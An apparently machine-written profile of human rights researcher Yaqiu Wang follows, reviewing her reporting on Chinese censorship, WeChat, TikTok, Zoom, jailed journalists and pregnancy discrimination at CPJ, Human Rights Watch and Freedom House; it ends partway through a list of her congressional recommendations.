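# Yaqiu Wang: career and public work on human rights and censorship in China

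## Education and early work on press freedom

Yaqiu Wang is a China-born human rights researcher who studies how the Chinese government censors, monitors and punishes speech in China and abroad. She has worked at the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), Human Rights Watch and Freedom House, and has since held fellowships at the University of Chicago and the University of Pennsylvania. According to the Oslo Freedom Forum's short biography *Yaqiu Wang*, she has testified before the US Congress several times and major news outlets frequently quote her.

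Wang grew up in a village in southeast China. She was born outside the one-child policy, which then limited many couples to a single child, and she links this to her choice of work. As a teenager she went online every day to listen to Special English, a news program that the US broadcaster Voice of America read slowly for learners. "That's how I started to learn English," Wang (2021) told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US body of legislators and officials that monitors human rights and the rule of law in China. In the same statement, *Testimony of Yaqiu Wang*, she dated this to about 15 years earlier, around 2006, and said she was at the hearing partly because of "the relative internet freedom China once had."

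She went on to study at the University of South Carolina and earned a master's degree in international affairs at George Washington University. Her biographies at CPJ and at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, list only the master's degree, without a year.

### The controls she wrote about

China's internet was freer in Wang's teens than it is today, but the authorities were already building systems to control it. According to China Books Review (2026), they started work in the late 1990s on the Great Firewall, which keeps people in China from many foreign websites through blocks and filters, and on a companion system called Golden Shield. On a Lawfare podcast, Wang named Facebook, X, Google and the New York Times among the sites that people in China cannot open. Chinese internet companies also censor their own users on the government's orders, and much of Wang's early reporting concerns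 this censorship.

Controls tightened after Xi Jinping became leader of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in 2012. In April 2014, the authorities detained Gao Yu, a well-known journalist, on charges of leaking state secrets. *China's Media Regulator Places New Restrictions on Journalists and News Organizations*, by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, describes a June 2014 circular that barred journalists from reporting outside their region or field, and from writing critical reports without their editors' approval. In July 2015, police across the country rounded up more than 200 civil rights lawyers and their colleagues, according to the Taipei Times (2015). By 2016, Freedom House, a US group that rates countries on political freedom, had ranked China the world's worst abuser of internet freedom for two years running.

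### From freelance writing to CPJ

Wang began as a freelance writer on Chinese civil society. Her articles appeared in Foreign Policy, The Atlantic and China Change, a website that, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Author Archives*, works with China's democracy advocates to present their views in English. She also wrote for China Brief, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, about internet governance in 2014 and about community corrections after the CCP abolished "re-education through labor," a form of detention without trial. The Jamestown Foundation's *Yaqiu Wang* page lists both pieces.

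In March 2015, Yaqiu Wang joined a ChinaFile discussion titled "Dark Days for Women in China?", prompted by the arrest of five feminists. According to Foreign Policy's *China's Feminist Five*, the women had planned to mark International Women's Day by handing out stickers about sexual harassment on public transportation. They were unknown abroad before the arrest. The authorities freed them on bail in April, but the gender scholar Wang Zheng noted in a statement on China Change that the charges still stood. In May, ChinaFile published Yaqiu Wang's feature "Invasion of the Body Snatchers," which begins in a township hospital in Henan province.

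By that summer she was writing for the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a nonprofit that defends journalists' right to report without fear of reprisal. Her first title there was Northeast Asia correspondent, according to CPJ's author page, *Yaqiu Wang*. In 2016, besides China, she covered pressure on the press in Japan and an election in Mongolia. By early 2017 CPJ listed her as Asia research associate.

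One of her first long pieces for CPJ, *In China, harsh penalties for ‘false news’ make it harder for reporters* (2015), covered an amendment to Article 291 of the criminal law. From November 1, 2015, anyone who invented false information about disasters, epidemics or police matters, or who knowingly spread it and caused "serious social disorder," could go to prison for up to seven years. Wang questioned who decides what is false. Death tolls are politically sensitive in China and many people distrust the official ones, yet those who investigate independently risk arrest. If the state's figure is the only one permitted, a reporter who finds a different one has invented false information under the law.

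She cited the recent case of Wang Xiaolu, a reporter at the business magazine Caijing. Police arrested him in August 2015 after he wrote that a regulator was examining ways for securities companies to pull money out of the stock market, and he then apologized for the article on state television. A Chinese journalist who declined to be named contrasted this case for her with one from October 2015, when officials did nothing after many outlets, including the state broadcaster CCTV, wrongly reported the death of a famous songwriter. This is only one anecdote, but it fits the journalist's claim that such laws exist to stop people "saying things the government doesn't like."

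The same article described a 2013 court ruling that allowed up to three years in jail for a libelous post forwarded by at least 500 people or viewed by at least 5,000. A few months later, Wang had a first-hand account of how the ruling affected ordinary users.

### Inside Weibo's censorship department

At the end of 2015, a former censor at Weibo, Sina's Chinese microblogging site, contacted the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) through social media and gave it several hundred pages of internal logs. In March 2016, CPJ published an interview, *Read and delete*, and an analysis of the logs, *The business of censorship*. China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News* credits the analysis to Wang.

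The man said orders came from many government agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China ranked highest, but even the Ministry of Agriculture could have a post removed. Officials sent their demands through messaging apps to a government relations specialist at Sina, who passed them to the censorship managers. Some demands named a specific account or post, while others were vague guidelines that the specialist brought back from government meetings. About ten managers in Beijing turned these demands into instructions. At the peak, in 2012 and 2013, some 150 employees in Tianjin carried them out, working ten-hour day shifts and 14-hour night shifts. Software first flagged suspect posts using a list of sensitive words, which grew from 2,000 to more than 10,000 during his time there, and a person then decided what to do with each post.

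Staff also compiled censored posts into what they called the "big form," which headquarters sent to the Beijing police, who might order more deletions. The man knew of no specific arrest that resulted from the form, but he recalled a manager saying that the police needed it to arrest people.

Besides deleting posts, censors could block users from sharing them, make them "invisible" to everyone but their unsuspecting authors, or suspend or permanently remove accounts. Wang's analysis shows that managers chose among these tools according to how much censorship they thought each case needed. Her main example is the Southern Weekly affair of January 2013. Journalists at that newspaper in Guangdong province found that someone had rewritten their new year editorial to praise the CCP, and they blamed the provincial propaganda chief, Tuo Zhen. On January 3, managers told staff to clear posts that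 attacked him or called for his resignation but to leave "ordinary negative posts" alone. On January 7, they told staff mainly to block sharing, and to make posts invisible only if they were extreme ones that attacked the party or called for protests. That entry ended, "Do not overkill." Two days later, the order was that "this must be completely killed," in response to news that the publisher of the Beijing News had threatened to resign rather than reprint an official editorial.

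Wang argues that Sina had a commercial reason to limit its censorship, because censorship drives users away and a social media company depends on their activity. Staff were told in a log entry of January 4 not to be stricter than Tencent, then Sina's rival in microblogging. Too little censorship carried a worse risk, since an earlier Chinese microblogging site, Fanfou, had been offline for 16 months after its users posted about riots in Xinjiang. Managers therefore looked for the lightest measure that would still satisfy the government. They had less room to do this on the most sensitive subjects. After an attack on a police station in Xinjiang in July 2011, staff were to allow reposts of official news and to censor "resolutely" anything that blamed the police or ethnic policy.

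Employees also treated some users differently from others. Delegates to China's annual legislative sessions had a label that exempted them from censorship even when their posts contained flagged words. Verified users who often criticized the government had a different label, and a censor read everything they posted as soon as it appeared. Lower-level staff had less discretion. According to a log entry about a street clash in Guangzhou, they were to ask a supervisor when unsure about a widely shared post. Individuals used what discretion they had differently. Some looked for dissenters beyond their assigned tasks, while Wang's source, for a while, helped people recover accounts, taught them how to get around the word list, and told prominent users which agency had ordered their removal. He eventually decided that this was not enough and left.

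CPJ could not verify its anonymous source's account, and Sina would not confirm the documents. He said he left in 2013, but the logs run to late 2014, and neither article explains how he got the later ones. However, the entries of January 3 and 7 match purported propaganda directives that China Digital Times had published under the same dates, and researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had separately documented "invisible" posts in 2014. Later accounts describe much the same work. Radio Free Asia's *Former Chinese Censor Calls on Social Media Users to Stand Up* features a former Weibo reviewer speaking under his own name, and a China Books Review (2026) piece follows a censor in Tianjin whose screen showed the worst phrases in red and milder ones in orange. It is hard to say how independent these accounts are of CPJ's source, since he was anonymous. His broad description of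 the routine seems reliable, while his views on how it affected people are informed opinion.

He said that original posting fell quickly after the 2013 ruling, and that people grew reluctant to mention even what they had seen in their daily lives. He thought this was mainly because the rules were unclear, and users who cannot tell what will get them into trouble learn to say less. He also wondered whether more Chinese speakers would have bypassed the Great Firewall to reach Twitter if Weibo had not existed.

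### Critics abroad

Critics who got around China's internet censorship or left the country still faced pressure. That same month, Wang wrote CPJ's *China’s overseas critics under pressure from smear campaigns, cyber attacks*, an early piece on what researchers now call transnational repression, a government's efforts to silence, threaten or punish its critics in other countries. Sheng Xue, a journalist who had moved to Canada after the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, told CPJ of more than 150 hostile articles under a single byline, doctored photos, and fake escort advertisements with her face on them. Wen Yunchao, a blogger in New York, received over 200 anonymous calls in one day. Someone had also opened a Twitter account in the name of his 14-year-old son and used it to call Wen a spy.

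Wang and Sheng both suspected the Chinese government or people connected to it, but said they could not prove it. Wang made no more specific claim. Sheng believed that a man she had met at a conference in 2006 had written the articles, but that would not establish whether he was acting for someone else. The harm is easier to establish than who was responsible. Sheng's sister, who had once been supportive, had begun pressing her to stop criticizing Beijing. Wang returned to the subject of the Chinese state's reach abroad at Human Rights Watch, in her research on WeChat and TikTok.

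### Counting the jailed

Proof was also a problem for CPJ's best-known statistic, the census of journalists in prison that it publishes every December. In *Turkey’s crackdown propels number of journalists in jail worldwide to record high*, CPJ's editorial director, Beiser (2016), reported 259 worldwide, including 81 in Turkey and 38 in China. The census counts journalists in prison at 12:01 a.m. on December 1. It includes only people who report news or comment on public affairs, in any medium, and whom CPJ has confirmed are in government custody because of their work. It leaves out journalists who are missing and those who were jailed and freed between censuses, so the Chinese figure is a minimum.

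Wang wrote *Weighing China jailed cases amid censorship and fear* (2016), CPJ's commentary on its 2016 count of journalists jailed in China. She gave the total as seven fewer than in 2015, which makes the 2015 figure 45. Radio Free Asia's *China Holds 38 Journalists Behind Bars in 2016* (2016) also gave 45 for 2015, but CPJ's own report from that year, *China, Egypt imprison record numbers of journalists* (Beiser, 2015), gave 49. Neither Wang nor Beiser explained the difference. CPJ's 2019 revision of its historical figures cannot be the reason, because 45 was already in print by December 2016.

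Wang argued that the fall did not mean the press had become freer. Over the same year, China had cracked down on human rights news sites, banned original reporting on the internet, stopped journalists from traveling and tightened its control over Hong Kong's media. Part of the fall also came from changes in whom CPJ counted. In September 2014, police had detained managers and editors of the 21st Century Media Group, a business publisher, accusing them of extorting money from companies in return for favorable coverage. CPJ left them out of its 2014 census but added nine of them in 2015, because interviews and foreign press reports suggested that they had really been detained for their critical reporting. Then two people involved in one company's stock market listing told CPJ that the group's flagship newspaper had threatened the company with bad coverage unless it cooperated. CPJ took all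 nine off the 2016 list, although it believed some were still in jail.

Nine is a large number relative to these totals. CPJ counted 44 in 2014, 49 in 2015 and 38 in 2016. Excluding the nine lowers its published 2015 figure to 40 and leaves 2016 unchanged. If the 2015 count was instead 45 and included the nine, it drops to 36, and the total rises slightly in 2016. Wang was right not to read the decline as progress. But excluding the nine also eliminates the "record" CPJ had announced for China in 2015, which is awkward for the organization.

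Most of her essay is about how hard it was to learn anything. She approached employees of the group, former colleagues of the detained journalists and veteran reporters. Some talked and some declined, but more often she never heard back. A journalism professor she was messaging on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, stopped replying when she asked about the case. Families kept quiet because police often told them that publicity would make things worse, and CPJ withheld news of one sick prisoner at his family's request. She searched the government's national database of verdicts, which holds millions of cases, and found none for the journalists on CPJ's list. Police officers she telephoned usually said they knew nothing. One in Beijing, hearing that she was a native speaker, lectured her for five minutes about betraying her "motherland" by working for an anti-China organization in America.

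Wang often wished she could do this work in China, where she could win people's trust in person. China had already refused visas to CPJ, and from January 1, 2017, a new law required foreign nongovernmental organizations to register with the Ministry of Public Security and open their operations to the police. She thought a CPJ presence there looked "completely unlikely." In early 2017, she wrote one of her last articles for CPJ, about Chinese citizens who faced harassment or jail for talking to foreign reporters.

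## Human Rights Watch: Chinese apps abroad and discrimination against women at work

Wang joined Human Rights Watch, a New York organization that investigates abuses around the world, sometime between early 2017 and September 2018. The earliest article on her author page there, about China's #MeToo movement, is dated September 17, 2018. She was still a China researcher in June 2021 and had become a senior researcher by that November. Her last listed article appeared on August 14, 2023, and her next job was at Freedom House. Her Human Rights Watch colleague Maya Wang did the organization's research on mass surveillance in Xinjiang and elsewhere in China, including the use of biometrics and artificial intelligence, according to its *Maya Wang* page.

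### WeChat and Chinese speakers abroad

*How China’s Censorship Machine Crosses Borders* (2019), an essay Wang wrote for Human Rights Watch, is about immigrants who live in a free country but get their news from a censored internet. She gives the example of an acquaintance in New York who posted on WeChat in September 2016 that he would watch the debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on a Chinese website, though he had attended graduate school in the United States and could have watched it on television. She developed the argument in *WeChat Is a Trap for China’s Diaspora* (2020) and in her November 2021 testimony to the CECC.

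China blocks many foreign apps, so anyone abroad who wants to keep in touch with people there needs WeChat. The app, owned by Tencent, combines messaging with news, payments and other services. Some of the emigrants Wang interviewed had no other messaging app. Wang told the commission that WeChat had an estimated 100 to 200 million users outside China, and an average of 19 million daily users in the United States. She cited a survey of Mandarin speakers in Australia in which 60 percent named WeChat as their main source of news and only 23 percent regularly used mainstream Australian media.

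Chinese-language news outlets abroad have followed their readers onto WeChat, where their articles face the same censorship as domestic ones. Even a story written by a New York outlet for Chinese New Yorkers has to get past Chinese censors. Wang cited an Australian study that found almost no political news on WeChat news accounts for immigrants, but plenty on the Mandarin service of SBS, a public broadcaster. She thinks this helps explain why many emigrants share Beijing's views on human rights, though the study does not show that reading the accounts changes anyone's mind. Wang also offers other reasons, including that people keep to familiar sources and that those who grew up hearing that hostile "foreign forces" lie behind criticism of the government can find such criticism jarring.

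Her most specific example is Jenny Kwan, a member of Canada's parliament. On September 6, 2017, Kwan posted a statement on WeChat praising the young people of the Umbrella Movement, the 2014 protests for democracy in Hong Kong. It got 100 views, one like and three comments before it disappeared. In December 2018, Kwan told Wang by email that "WeChat management" had deleted the post, and that her office had noticed only because Wang asked. The deletion may therefore have gone unnoticed for more than a year. Nothing in the email supports Wang's statement to the commission that the post "quickly disappeared."

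Wang blamed the Chinese government for the deletion, but she cited neither an official order nor an explanation from Tencent. Her conclusion is plausible because WeChat blocked terms connected with the Hong Kong protests, and the Weibo logs she had analyzed at CPJ show how a company can censor for the government without receiving an order about each post. In a later, more prominent case, Chinese censors removed a WeChat post by Prime Minister Scott Morrison in December 2020, according to a Human Rights Watch (2023) submission to an Australian committee. Morrison was responding to a Chinese official who had tweeted a doctored picture of an Australian soldier hurting an Afghan child.

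WeChat also collects a great deal of data. Chinese law requires internet companies to keep logs for at least six months to assist law enforcement, and WeChat's privacy policy lets it disclose user information at the government's request. Wang concludes that the government can learn whom emigrants meet, when and where, to whom they send money, and who pays for dinner. In her 2020 essay she added that users abroad come under separate, Singapore-based terms and privacy policies, and that it was unclear whether WeChat shared their information with the Chinese government. She left this caveat out of her 2021 testimony, though it would have helped legislators distinguish a risk from an established practice. Citizen Lab did find that WeChat monitors users outside China and uses their data to improve its censorship of accounts registered in China.

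Like the former Weibo censor, Wang argues that unclear rules make people censor themselves, even those who use WeChat only to talk to people in China. She remembered from her own youth that when you cannot talk about something, "you gradually learn to avoid thinking about it," and she wrote that this habit can take a lifetime to lose.

### A generation behind the Great Firewall

*In China, the ‘Great Firewall’ Is Changing a Generation* (2020), Wang's essay for Politico, describes the freer internet she knew as a college student in China in the late 2000s, when she debated politics on Twitter and on Bullog, a Chinese blogging site. She also volunteered at legal aid centers for migrant workers, where she met human rights lawyers and children who had lost fingers operating printing machines. In 2009 she moved to Washington, planning to return one day and help China become freer.

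She argues that many people her age resent the Great Firewall, while many who started college after Xi took power defend it. The younger group believes it keeps out false information, protects social stability and gave China's technology companies room to grow. Her main example is the reaction to *Wuhan Diary*, the writer Fang Fang's account of the early coronavirus outbreak. Fang criticized local officials but not the central government. When the book came out in English in 2020, Chinese internet users, most of them young, accused Fang of giving the West something to use against China, and some published her home address.

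Wang attributes the change to the loss of other sources of information. The authorities blocked more foreign sites, jailed people for selling tools to get around the blocks, and silenced the writers and lawyers who had influenced her. Censors began using AI to find forbidden words inside images. Propaganda became easier to believe because people saw so little that contradicted it.

The essay has vivid examples but no survey data, and online posts are a poor guide to opinion in a country where censors delete dissent. Its evidence that young people have changed what they say in public is therefore stronger than its evidence that they have changed what they believe. Wang partly acknowledges this problem. Chinese students sometimes contact her privately to object to their government's abuses, and she writes that many others "live in silent fear."

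### The TikTok test

TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance developed for users outside China, reaches far more Americans than WeChat does. In October 2019, Wang and a colleague tested it by uploading clips of "Tank Man," who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing during the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Only the account holder could see the clip they posted to an account registered in Australia. Weibo's censors had used the same technique. Wang later told the CECC that the test took place in 2020, but her article about it, *Targeting TikTok’s Privacy Alone Misses a Larger Issue* (2020), came out that January and gives the date as "October."

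TikTok told her by email that it had "incorrectly partially restricted" the clip under its guidelines on "identifiable military information," and it reinstated the clip. Although she included this explanation in the article, a TikTok representative called her reporting "misleading" and demanded a retraction, which Human Rights Watch refused. Wang told the commission that she might have given in if she had been a researcher without an institution behind her.

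The clip shows that TikTok could hide a political video from viewers outside China while it still looked normal to its owner, but not why TikTok hid it. TikTok's explanation is possible, since the footage shows tanks, although a rule about military information seems an odd reason to hide a famous news clip from 1989. Wang also considered an innocent explanation, that poorly trained moderators were applying crude rules. A better test would have used many clips, including some of other countries' tanks, on accounts in several countries. Wang did not report how many clips she and her colleague uploaded or what happened to the others.

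The other incidents she cited are also hard to interpret. TikTok had few videos of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, but its parent company said few users had posted any. TikTok also suspended the American teenager Feroza Aziz after her video about the detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, went viral. TikTok said it had suspended her because it mistakenly flagged an earlier satirical video, which referred to Osama bin Laden, under its anti-terrorism policy.

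TikTok has repeatedly said that the Chinese government has never asked it to remove content, and that it would refuse such a request. Wang doubts that any Chinese company can keep this promise, because all of them are subject to the CCP. ByteDance has had an internal party committee since 2017. In 2018, after a regulator shut down its joke app, ByteDance's founder publicly apologized for straying from "socialist core values." Executives also face personal danger. In 2017, Chinese agents abducted the billionaire Xiao Jianhua from a Hong Kong hotel.

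*TikTok and US national security* presents the opposing case, that TikTok is a commercial enterprise and ByteDance has tried to separate its Chinese and foreign businesses so that it can sell abroad. According to the study, officials' attempts to control the company have targeted its Chinese services. However, Wang noted in *Chinese Tech Firms Fueling Beijing's Repression* (2020) that ByteDance had censored criticism of the Chinese government on another product, a news app in Indonesia, from 2018 to mid-2020.

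DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) found that outsiders could not know whether Beijing exerted any special control over the platform. It also found that CCP influence operations used Facebook and X far more than TikTok. Wang had warned Congress in 2021 that outsiders could not tell which content TikTok promoted or suppressed because of government influence. This evidence makes a good case that there is a risk, but nobody has established that the Chinese government directly controls what TikTok shows abroad.

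### Zoom and the price of market access

There was much better evidence about Zoom, the American video-meeting company. Zoom confirmed in June 2020 that it had suspended three accounts at the Chinese government's demand, as Elegant (2020) reported in *Zoom’s censorship stumble is a familiar narrative for tech*. The account holders, in the United States and Hong Kong, had hosted events to commemorate the Tiananmen crackdown. Zoom later reinstated the accounts. It said the Chinese authorities had told it to comply with "local law," but Wang replied in *China’s Zoom Bomb* (2020) that Chinese law does not prohibit talking about Tiananmen or joining international discussions. She urged foreign companies to adopt common codes of conduct and resist together, since Beijing "can't get rid of all foreign companies." She did not explain what would stop one company from giving in while its competitors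 held out.

In December 2020, US prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, a Zoom executive in China, with conspiring to shut down such meetings. Wang examined the 47-page complaint in *How Zoom Violated its Own Terms of Service* (2020). During a private meeting on June 3, people emailed Zoom with false reports of terrorism, violence or child pornography. Jin alerted a colleague in the United States, who ended the meeting and suspended the host without investigating. The next day, accounts with pictures of naked women and the Islamic State flag joined another meeting, and complaints about those accounts became the grounds for closing it.

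Wang argued that the American colleague must have known what was going on. Jin had earlier suggested putting a host's account in "quarantine" for 24 hours, as if Zoom were having technical trouble. Zoom said it had learned of Jin's violations only through an internal investigation, and it fired him. It also promised that Chinese government requests would no longer affect anyone outside mainland China. Wang pointed out that this did not help users inside the country. No court had yet tested the complaint's allegations, but the complaint quoted internal messages, and few foreign companies have disclosed how they handle Beijing's demands.

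### Rules for all platforms

In August 2020, President Trump issued orders barring US transactions with ByteDance and Tencent related to TikTok and WeChat. Wang took the threat from WeChat seriously but worried about a ban's effect on free speech and on communication between the US and China. She preferred laws that would apply to every technology company, wherever it was based.

In her 2021 testimony, Wang proposed requiring companies to collect as little data as possible on all users, assess how their business affects human rights, and disclose their moderation policies and enforcement, including what they remove at a government's request. She also asked the US government to invest in tools for getting around Chinese censorship and in training for Chinese-language journalists. She made the journalism request "not as an expert, but as a member of the Chinese immigrant community." She later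 had doubts about US government funding.

Collecting less data would protect users no matter who wanted the information, and independent news would give WeChat's readers an alternative. The disclosure rules are the weakest part of the plan, because a company that hides political censorship could also leave it out of its reports, so regulators would need a way to check. Still, her approach does not depend on who owns an app, which became relevant when a group of US investors took over TikTok's US operations in January 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Why Transferring TikTok to US Control Misses the Point* (2026) warned that the Trump administration was increasingly using oversight of technology and media companies to bring them into line with its policies.

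Wang made related proposals in two later testimonies. In *Testimony to U.S. Commission on International Religious Freedom Hearing* (2022), given in December, she described how China uses censorship and surveillance to suppress religion at home and abroad. In *Testimony to the US House Committee on Rules* (2023), given in May, she described how Beijing uses access to its market to make companies such as Apple and Volkswagen comply with its demands or overlook abuses. She asked Congress to require human rights checks from all companies operating in the United States.

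### Pregnancy and work under the two-child policy

Wang researched and wrote *Take Maternity Leave and You'll Be Replaced* (2021), her longest study at Human Rights Watch. The 37-page report is about how employers in China treated women after January 2016, when the government began allowing all couples to have two children. A popular online saying described a childless woman as an "extra-large time bomb" that would explode twice, once for each maternity leave.

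Wang could not carry out a survey in China, so she used Chinese surveys, press reports, social media posts and job advertisements, and interviewed women's rights activists. She also searched the government's database of court verdicts and found 67 lawsuits over pregnancy in 26 provinces, most of them brought by women whose employers had fired them or not renewed their contracts. The true number is almost certainly much larger, because the database omits many cases.

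Many job advertisements asked for men or for women who already had children. On the government's national civil service lists, 19 percent of posts for 2018 and 2019 specified a preference or requirement for men, as did 11 percent in 2020. In a 2020 survey by the recruitment site Zhilian Zhaopin, 58 percent of women said recruiters had asked whether they had or wanted children, compared with nearly 20 percent of men. Some employers made women sign promises not to become pregnant for several years, or assigned them turns to have children. A company in Shandong province fined a woman 2,000 yuan (about $300) for having her second child in 2016 when her turn was in 2020.

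Longer leave for mothers alone gave companies another reason to prefer men, because it made employing women more expensive. National law guarantees mothers at least 98 days of paid leave but gives fathers none. After the policy changed, 30 of China's 31 provincial-level governments lengthened maternity leave, in some provinces to 188 days, while local paternity leave ranged from seven to 30 days. A social security fund pays for the leave if the employer has contributed to parental insurance. Otherwise the employer pays, and even an insured company has to cover the absent employee's work.

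Chinese law forbids firing a woman because she is pregnant, but it is hard to prove that pregnancy was the reason. Liu Yiran, who worked for an internet company in Beijing, told her employer in May 2017 that she was pregnant. The company advertised a job with the same duties, and in July it gave her position to someone else and stopped paying her. An arbitration board rejected most of her claim, partly because she had only copies of her salary transfers and the company would not release her attendance records. The company also sued her for speaking publicly about the case. Women who win can get either their jobs back with lost pay or compensation. The compensation is generally two months' salary for each year of service, which is very little for a recent hire.

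The report's evidence that this discrimination was widespread is convincing, but it is less clear how much of it the two-child policy caused. In its press release, *China* (2021), Human Rights Watch said that the policy had made such discrimination "commonplace," but according to the report, there were no comparable data on whether employment discrimination had worsened. One legal aid center in Beijing saw a significant rise in dismissals of pregnant migrant workers. But in a 2014 survey of college graduates, when only some couples could have a second child, 59 percent of women said interviewers had asked whether they were only children or planned to have two. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, but employers were clearly worried about maternity leave before 2016. Wang could not see the full methods of many of the surveys and says she used them with caution.

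She recommended that China end all limits on the number of children, define gender discrimination in law, and ban job advertisements that specify whether applicants have children. She also called for larger fines, equal access to leave for mothers and fathers, and an end to the harassment of women's rights activists. The same week, the government announced that couples could have three children. Coverage of the report by KION, a California news outlet, featured a woman in Chengdu whom companies saw as a risk because she was in her 30s and might soon have a child. She worked in human resources and had asked job applicants the same questions herself. In February 2023, Wang called on China to abolish the three-child policy.

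That April, she testified to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee about China's political prisoners. In *Testimony to the US House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2023), she drew attention to women in custody, including Huang Xueqin, a journalist and leading figure in China's #MeToo movement, and four women detained after a vigil in Beijing during the 2022 protests against Covid restrictions.

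## Freedom House: directing research on China

Wang was research director for China, Hong Kong and Taiwan at Freedom House. According to a biography from the Tibet Office in Switzerland, she led Freedom House's research on human rights in China and on the Chinese government's influence abroad. Other biographies shorten her title to "research director for China."

Freedom House, founded in 1941, is best known for its country ratings, but it also ran programs in more than 140 countries, including emergency help for activists in danger. US foreign aid paid for most of these programs. According to Freedom House's account of the 2025 aid freeze, the State Department also covered half the yearly budget of *Freedom on the Net*, a report on internet freedom, while the main ratings, *Freedom in the World*, received no government money.

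Wang joined Freedom House between mid-August 2023, when her last Human Rights Watch article came out, and October 23, when The Diplomat, an online magazine about Asia, ran an essay that gave her new job title. She still held the job in late January 2025. By March 3, 2026, ChinaFile listed Freedom House among her previous employers. Her biographies do not give the exact date she left or the reason. Freedom House laid off many of its staff in 2025, but that does not establish that she was one of them.

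### Essays and a count of protests

At Freedom House, Wang wrote most regularly for the *China Media Bulletin*, its monthly email newsletter about Chinese censorship, surveillance and propaganda. Issues opened with a signed essay, often by Wang, followed by several pages of unsigned news items that fell within the research she directed.

In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, she wrote about antisemitism on Chinese social media. Her essay in Freedom House's *Antisemitism surges online, Asian Games censorship, Hong Kong protester arrests* (2023) quotes a popular Weibo comment approving of Hitler and a state television program that claimed Jews controlled 70 percent of US wealth. She argued that because the CCP controls what stays online, the hate speech that censors leave up "reflects the regime's decisions." The television program is better evidence for this than the comment, because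 the Weibo logs she had studied at CPJ showed the company trying to censor as lightly as it safely could. Some hateful posts may therefore stay up only because no official has asked for their removal.

In her essay the next month, Wang returned to the subject of young Chinese people, many of whom she had described in 2020 as defenders of the Great Firewall. In November 2022, a fire killed at least ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where Covid restrictions had reportedly hindered escape and rescue. Tens of thousands of people across China then protested against the restrictions and CCP rule, many holding up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship. Wang's essay, published in Freedom House's *White Paper commemoration abroad, AI training rules, APEC protests* (2023), cites the organization's count of at least 72 protests in one week. She thought the protests' main effect was to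 show people how many others shared their views. A student who organized a protest on a US campus had expected only acquaintances to come, but about 300 people did.

This fits her earlier suspicion that fear was keeping many young people quiet. She also wrote that the new activists cared more than older ones about women, LGBT people, Uyghurs and Tibetans. Much of her evidence came from rallies and private gatherings she attended, so it describes activists better than it describes their generation.

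In several essays, Wang argued that governments should oppose the CCP without treating Chinese people as the enemy. After Taiwan's election in January 2024, she urged democracies to make support for Chinese democracy movements a priority (Wang, 2024). A year later, she applied the argument to Chinese scientists in the United States in *Prominent filmmaker sentenced; DeepSeek shadowed by censorship; Associates of exiled activist questioned* (Wang, 2025). She accepted that Chinese espionage was a real threat. But the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022, had shifted from espionage to minor violations of grant disclosure rules, and several prosecutions failed. Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars for his defense.

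Wang argued against such programs on practical as well as moral grounds. Freedom House had found that the FBI's part in the initiative made Chinese students more reluctant to report harassment by Beijing, which the FBI was also trying to stop. She quoted a scientist who no longer visited China: "I don't want trouble from either side." She also described dozens of online posts by students who said border officials had canceled their visas or employers had withdrawn job offers, and noted that she had not verified them.

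Some of her essays were more personal. In June 2024, Wang (2024) wrote about Chow Hang-tung, a jailed Hong Kong lawyer she had last seen in a crowded restaurant in the city during the 2019 protests. In September 2026, a Hong Kong court sentenced Chow to more than seven years in prison for organizing vigils for the victims of Tiananmen.

The other regular China publication was the China Dissent Monitor, a public database of protests with periodic reports. Freedom House launched it in 2022, before Wang arrived. It fell within her area, but by January 2026 its research lead was Kevin Slaten. In an interview with Freedom House, Slaten said the team searched Chinese social media every day for posts about protests and tried to save them before censors did their deletions, sometimes within minutes. The monitor also drew on other groups' information about minorities and activists, whose protests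 rarely appear on Chinese platforms.

Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2024) recorded 655 acts of dissent in the first three months of 2024, 21 percent more than a year earlier. Labor protests made up 57 percent of them. But protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by about half from the previous quarter after the government announced a campaign against "objectionable content" on video platforms. The total therefore depends on both how often people protest and how much the censors miss. It is a reasonable minimum, but small changes between periods are hard to interpret.

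### Testimony to the Senate

On September 12, 2024, Wang testified at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on laws that governments use against civil society. In her written statement, *Supporting Activists against CCP Repression*, Wang (2024) said the Chinese government increasingly used four laws to treat independent activism and journalism as crimes. The laws cover national security, foreign nongovernmental organizations, counterterrorism and counterespionage.

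She supported this with a list of prisoners. The lawyer Xu Zhiyong was serving 14 years for subversion. The journalist Huang Xueqin, whose case Wang had raised in Congress the year before, was serving five years for inciting subversion. The Uyghur scholars Rahile Dawut and Ilham Tohti were serving life sentences for separatism. In Hong Kong, the authorities had imprisoned more than a thousand people for exercising their rights to assembly and expression, many of them on national security grounds.

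The list shows how harshly China punishes dissent, but not that the four laws are responsible. The earliest of those laws dates from 2015, after Tohti received his sentence in 2014. The democracy activist Wang Bingzhang, also on her list, had been serving life for espionage since 2002. A case brought under one of the newer laws would have made her statement stronger.

Wang then listed forms of transnational repression: assault and harassment, cyberattacks, restrictions on travel, pressure on critics through other people, and deals with foreign governments to detain exiles and hand them over. During Xi's visit to San Francisco in November 2023, she said, members of pro-CCP groups harassed and in some cases beat Chinese, Hong Kong and Tibetan protesters. On US campuses, some Chinese students reported intimidation by classmates, and others said the authorities had harassed their families in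 China.

According to her statement, China was responsible for 25 percent of the cases in Freedom House's database of transnational repression. The database includes only cases its researchers could document, and some countries' operations are easier to detect than others'. All five footnotes in the statement cite Freedom House's own publications, but the US court cases she mentions offer outside support. In August 2024, a jury convicted Wang Shujun, who had posed as a dissident in New York, of spying on the democracy movement for China. Prosecutors had also charged Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors, with acting as a Chinese agent, though a charge is much weaker evidence than a conviction.

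She made seven recommendations. Congress should:

- publicize the cases of political prisoners, including little-known ones, and demand their unconditional release;
- keep funding support for prisoners, their families and their lawyers;
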